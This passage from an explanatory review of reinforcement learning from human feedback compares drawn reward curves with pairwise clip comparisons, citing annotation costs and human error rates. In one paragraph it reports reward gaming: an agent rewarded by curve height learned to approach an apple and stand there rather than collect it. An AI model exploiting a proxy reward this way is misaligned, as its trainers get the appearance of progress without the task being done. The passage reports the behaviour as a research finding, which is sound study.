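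Cabi and colleagues expect the method to work badly for tasks where speed matters or movements repeat, as in walking. A walking robot does not progress towards a final state, so an annotator has no progress to draw as a rising curve.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the height of such curves directly, without ranking. Their agent had to collect three apples without falling off a cliff, and it collected two on average. In each of the two rounds, a single contractor drew all the curves, with instructions to base them on the distance to the nearest apple. Differences in scale between people were therefore a smaller problem than for Cabi and colleagues. Drawing a curve for 50 steps, which is less than a second of play, took about 90 seconds, far longer than a live rating would.

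Using the level of the curve predictably meant that the agent could earn the most by walking up to an apple and standing there. Rahtz and colleagues had to add a 100-point bonus for when an apple seemed to disappear, which meant the agent had eaten it.

### Asking people to compare clips

Researchers can also skip the trace and ask people which of two recorded clips they prefer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, popularized this approach. The clips generally start from different situations, and the program selects the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, so that each answer is likely to be useful. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people may need to judge as little as 1% of an agent's actions.

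Collecting comparisons is still slow. Kompatscher and colleagues say it takes over 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to walk forward. Christiano and colleagues taught one to do a backflip with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. At that rate, a person makes about 150 comparisons in ten minutes, while a GUIDE rater supplies 1,200 ratings in the same time.

Direct comparisons contain errors too. Kompatscher and colleagues asked ten people with experience of reinforcement learning to compare clips of a hopping robot, telling them to prefer the robot that moved further right and to use height to break ties. Of the choices they made, 12.8% contradicted the robot's true reward. When people compared groups of clips instead of single ones, the error rate was 10.8%, and they supplied 86.7% more preferences in the same time.

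A choice that contradicts the official reward isn't always a mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot movements, each with its true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring movement because the other looked clumsy. No error rate is available for the pairs in Pref-GUIDE, but the maze games have an engineered reward, so Ji and Chen could calculate how often the labels conflict with it.

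Kompatscher and colleagues first tried recording every possible pair from each group comparison. If a person preferred one group of eight clips to another group of eight, this gave 8 · 8 = 64 pairs. The resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour, so the researchers switched to recording only as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group, in this case eight. Pref-GUIDE also takes every possible pair from a few judgements, which gives its 45 pairs, and Ji and Chen didn't test whether fewer would work better.

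A person who compares recordings can watch each clip again and judge two ways of doing the same task, even if the agent tried them an hour apart. Pairs from a trace always come from the same few seconds, and the rater never considered the two clips together. But a choice between long clips doesn't show which moments decided it, whereas a rating in GUIDE applies to just three images. Direct comparison also requires recordings and a person with time to watch them, so it doesn't suit an agent that has to learn while it acts.

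*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says that comparisons are popular because people are assumed to find them easier than absolute scores. Researchers who choose comparisons for this reason often haven't tested the assumption in their own setting. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback and argues for a wider range.

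Ratings can also be combined with comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to pick the best items from a large pool on a small budget. Early comparisons are often wasted, since two poor items may end up in the same pair. Evaluators can instead start with quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the items worth considering, then use comparisons to rank the good ones. In simulations, the paper's method for combining the two beat the few existing alternatives. A trainer could similarly use a live trace to find an agent's most promising attempts, then compare recordings of only those.
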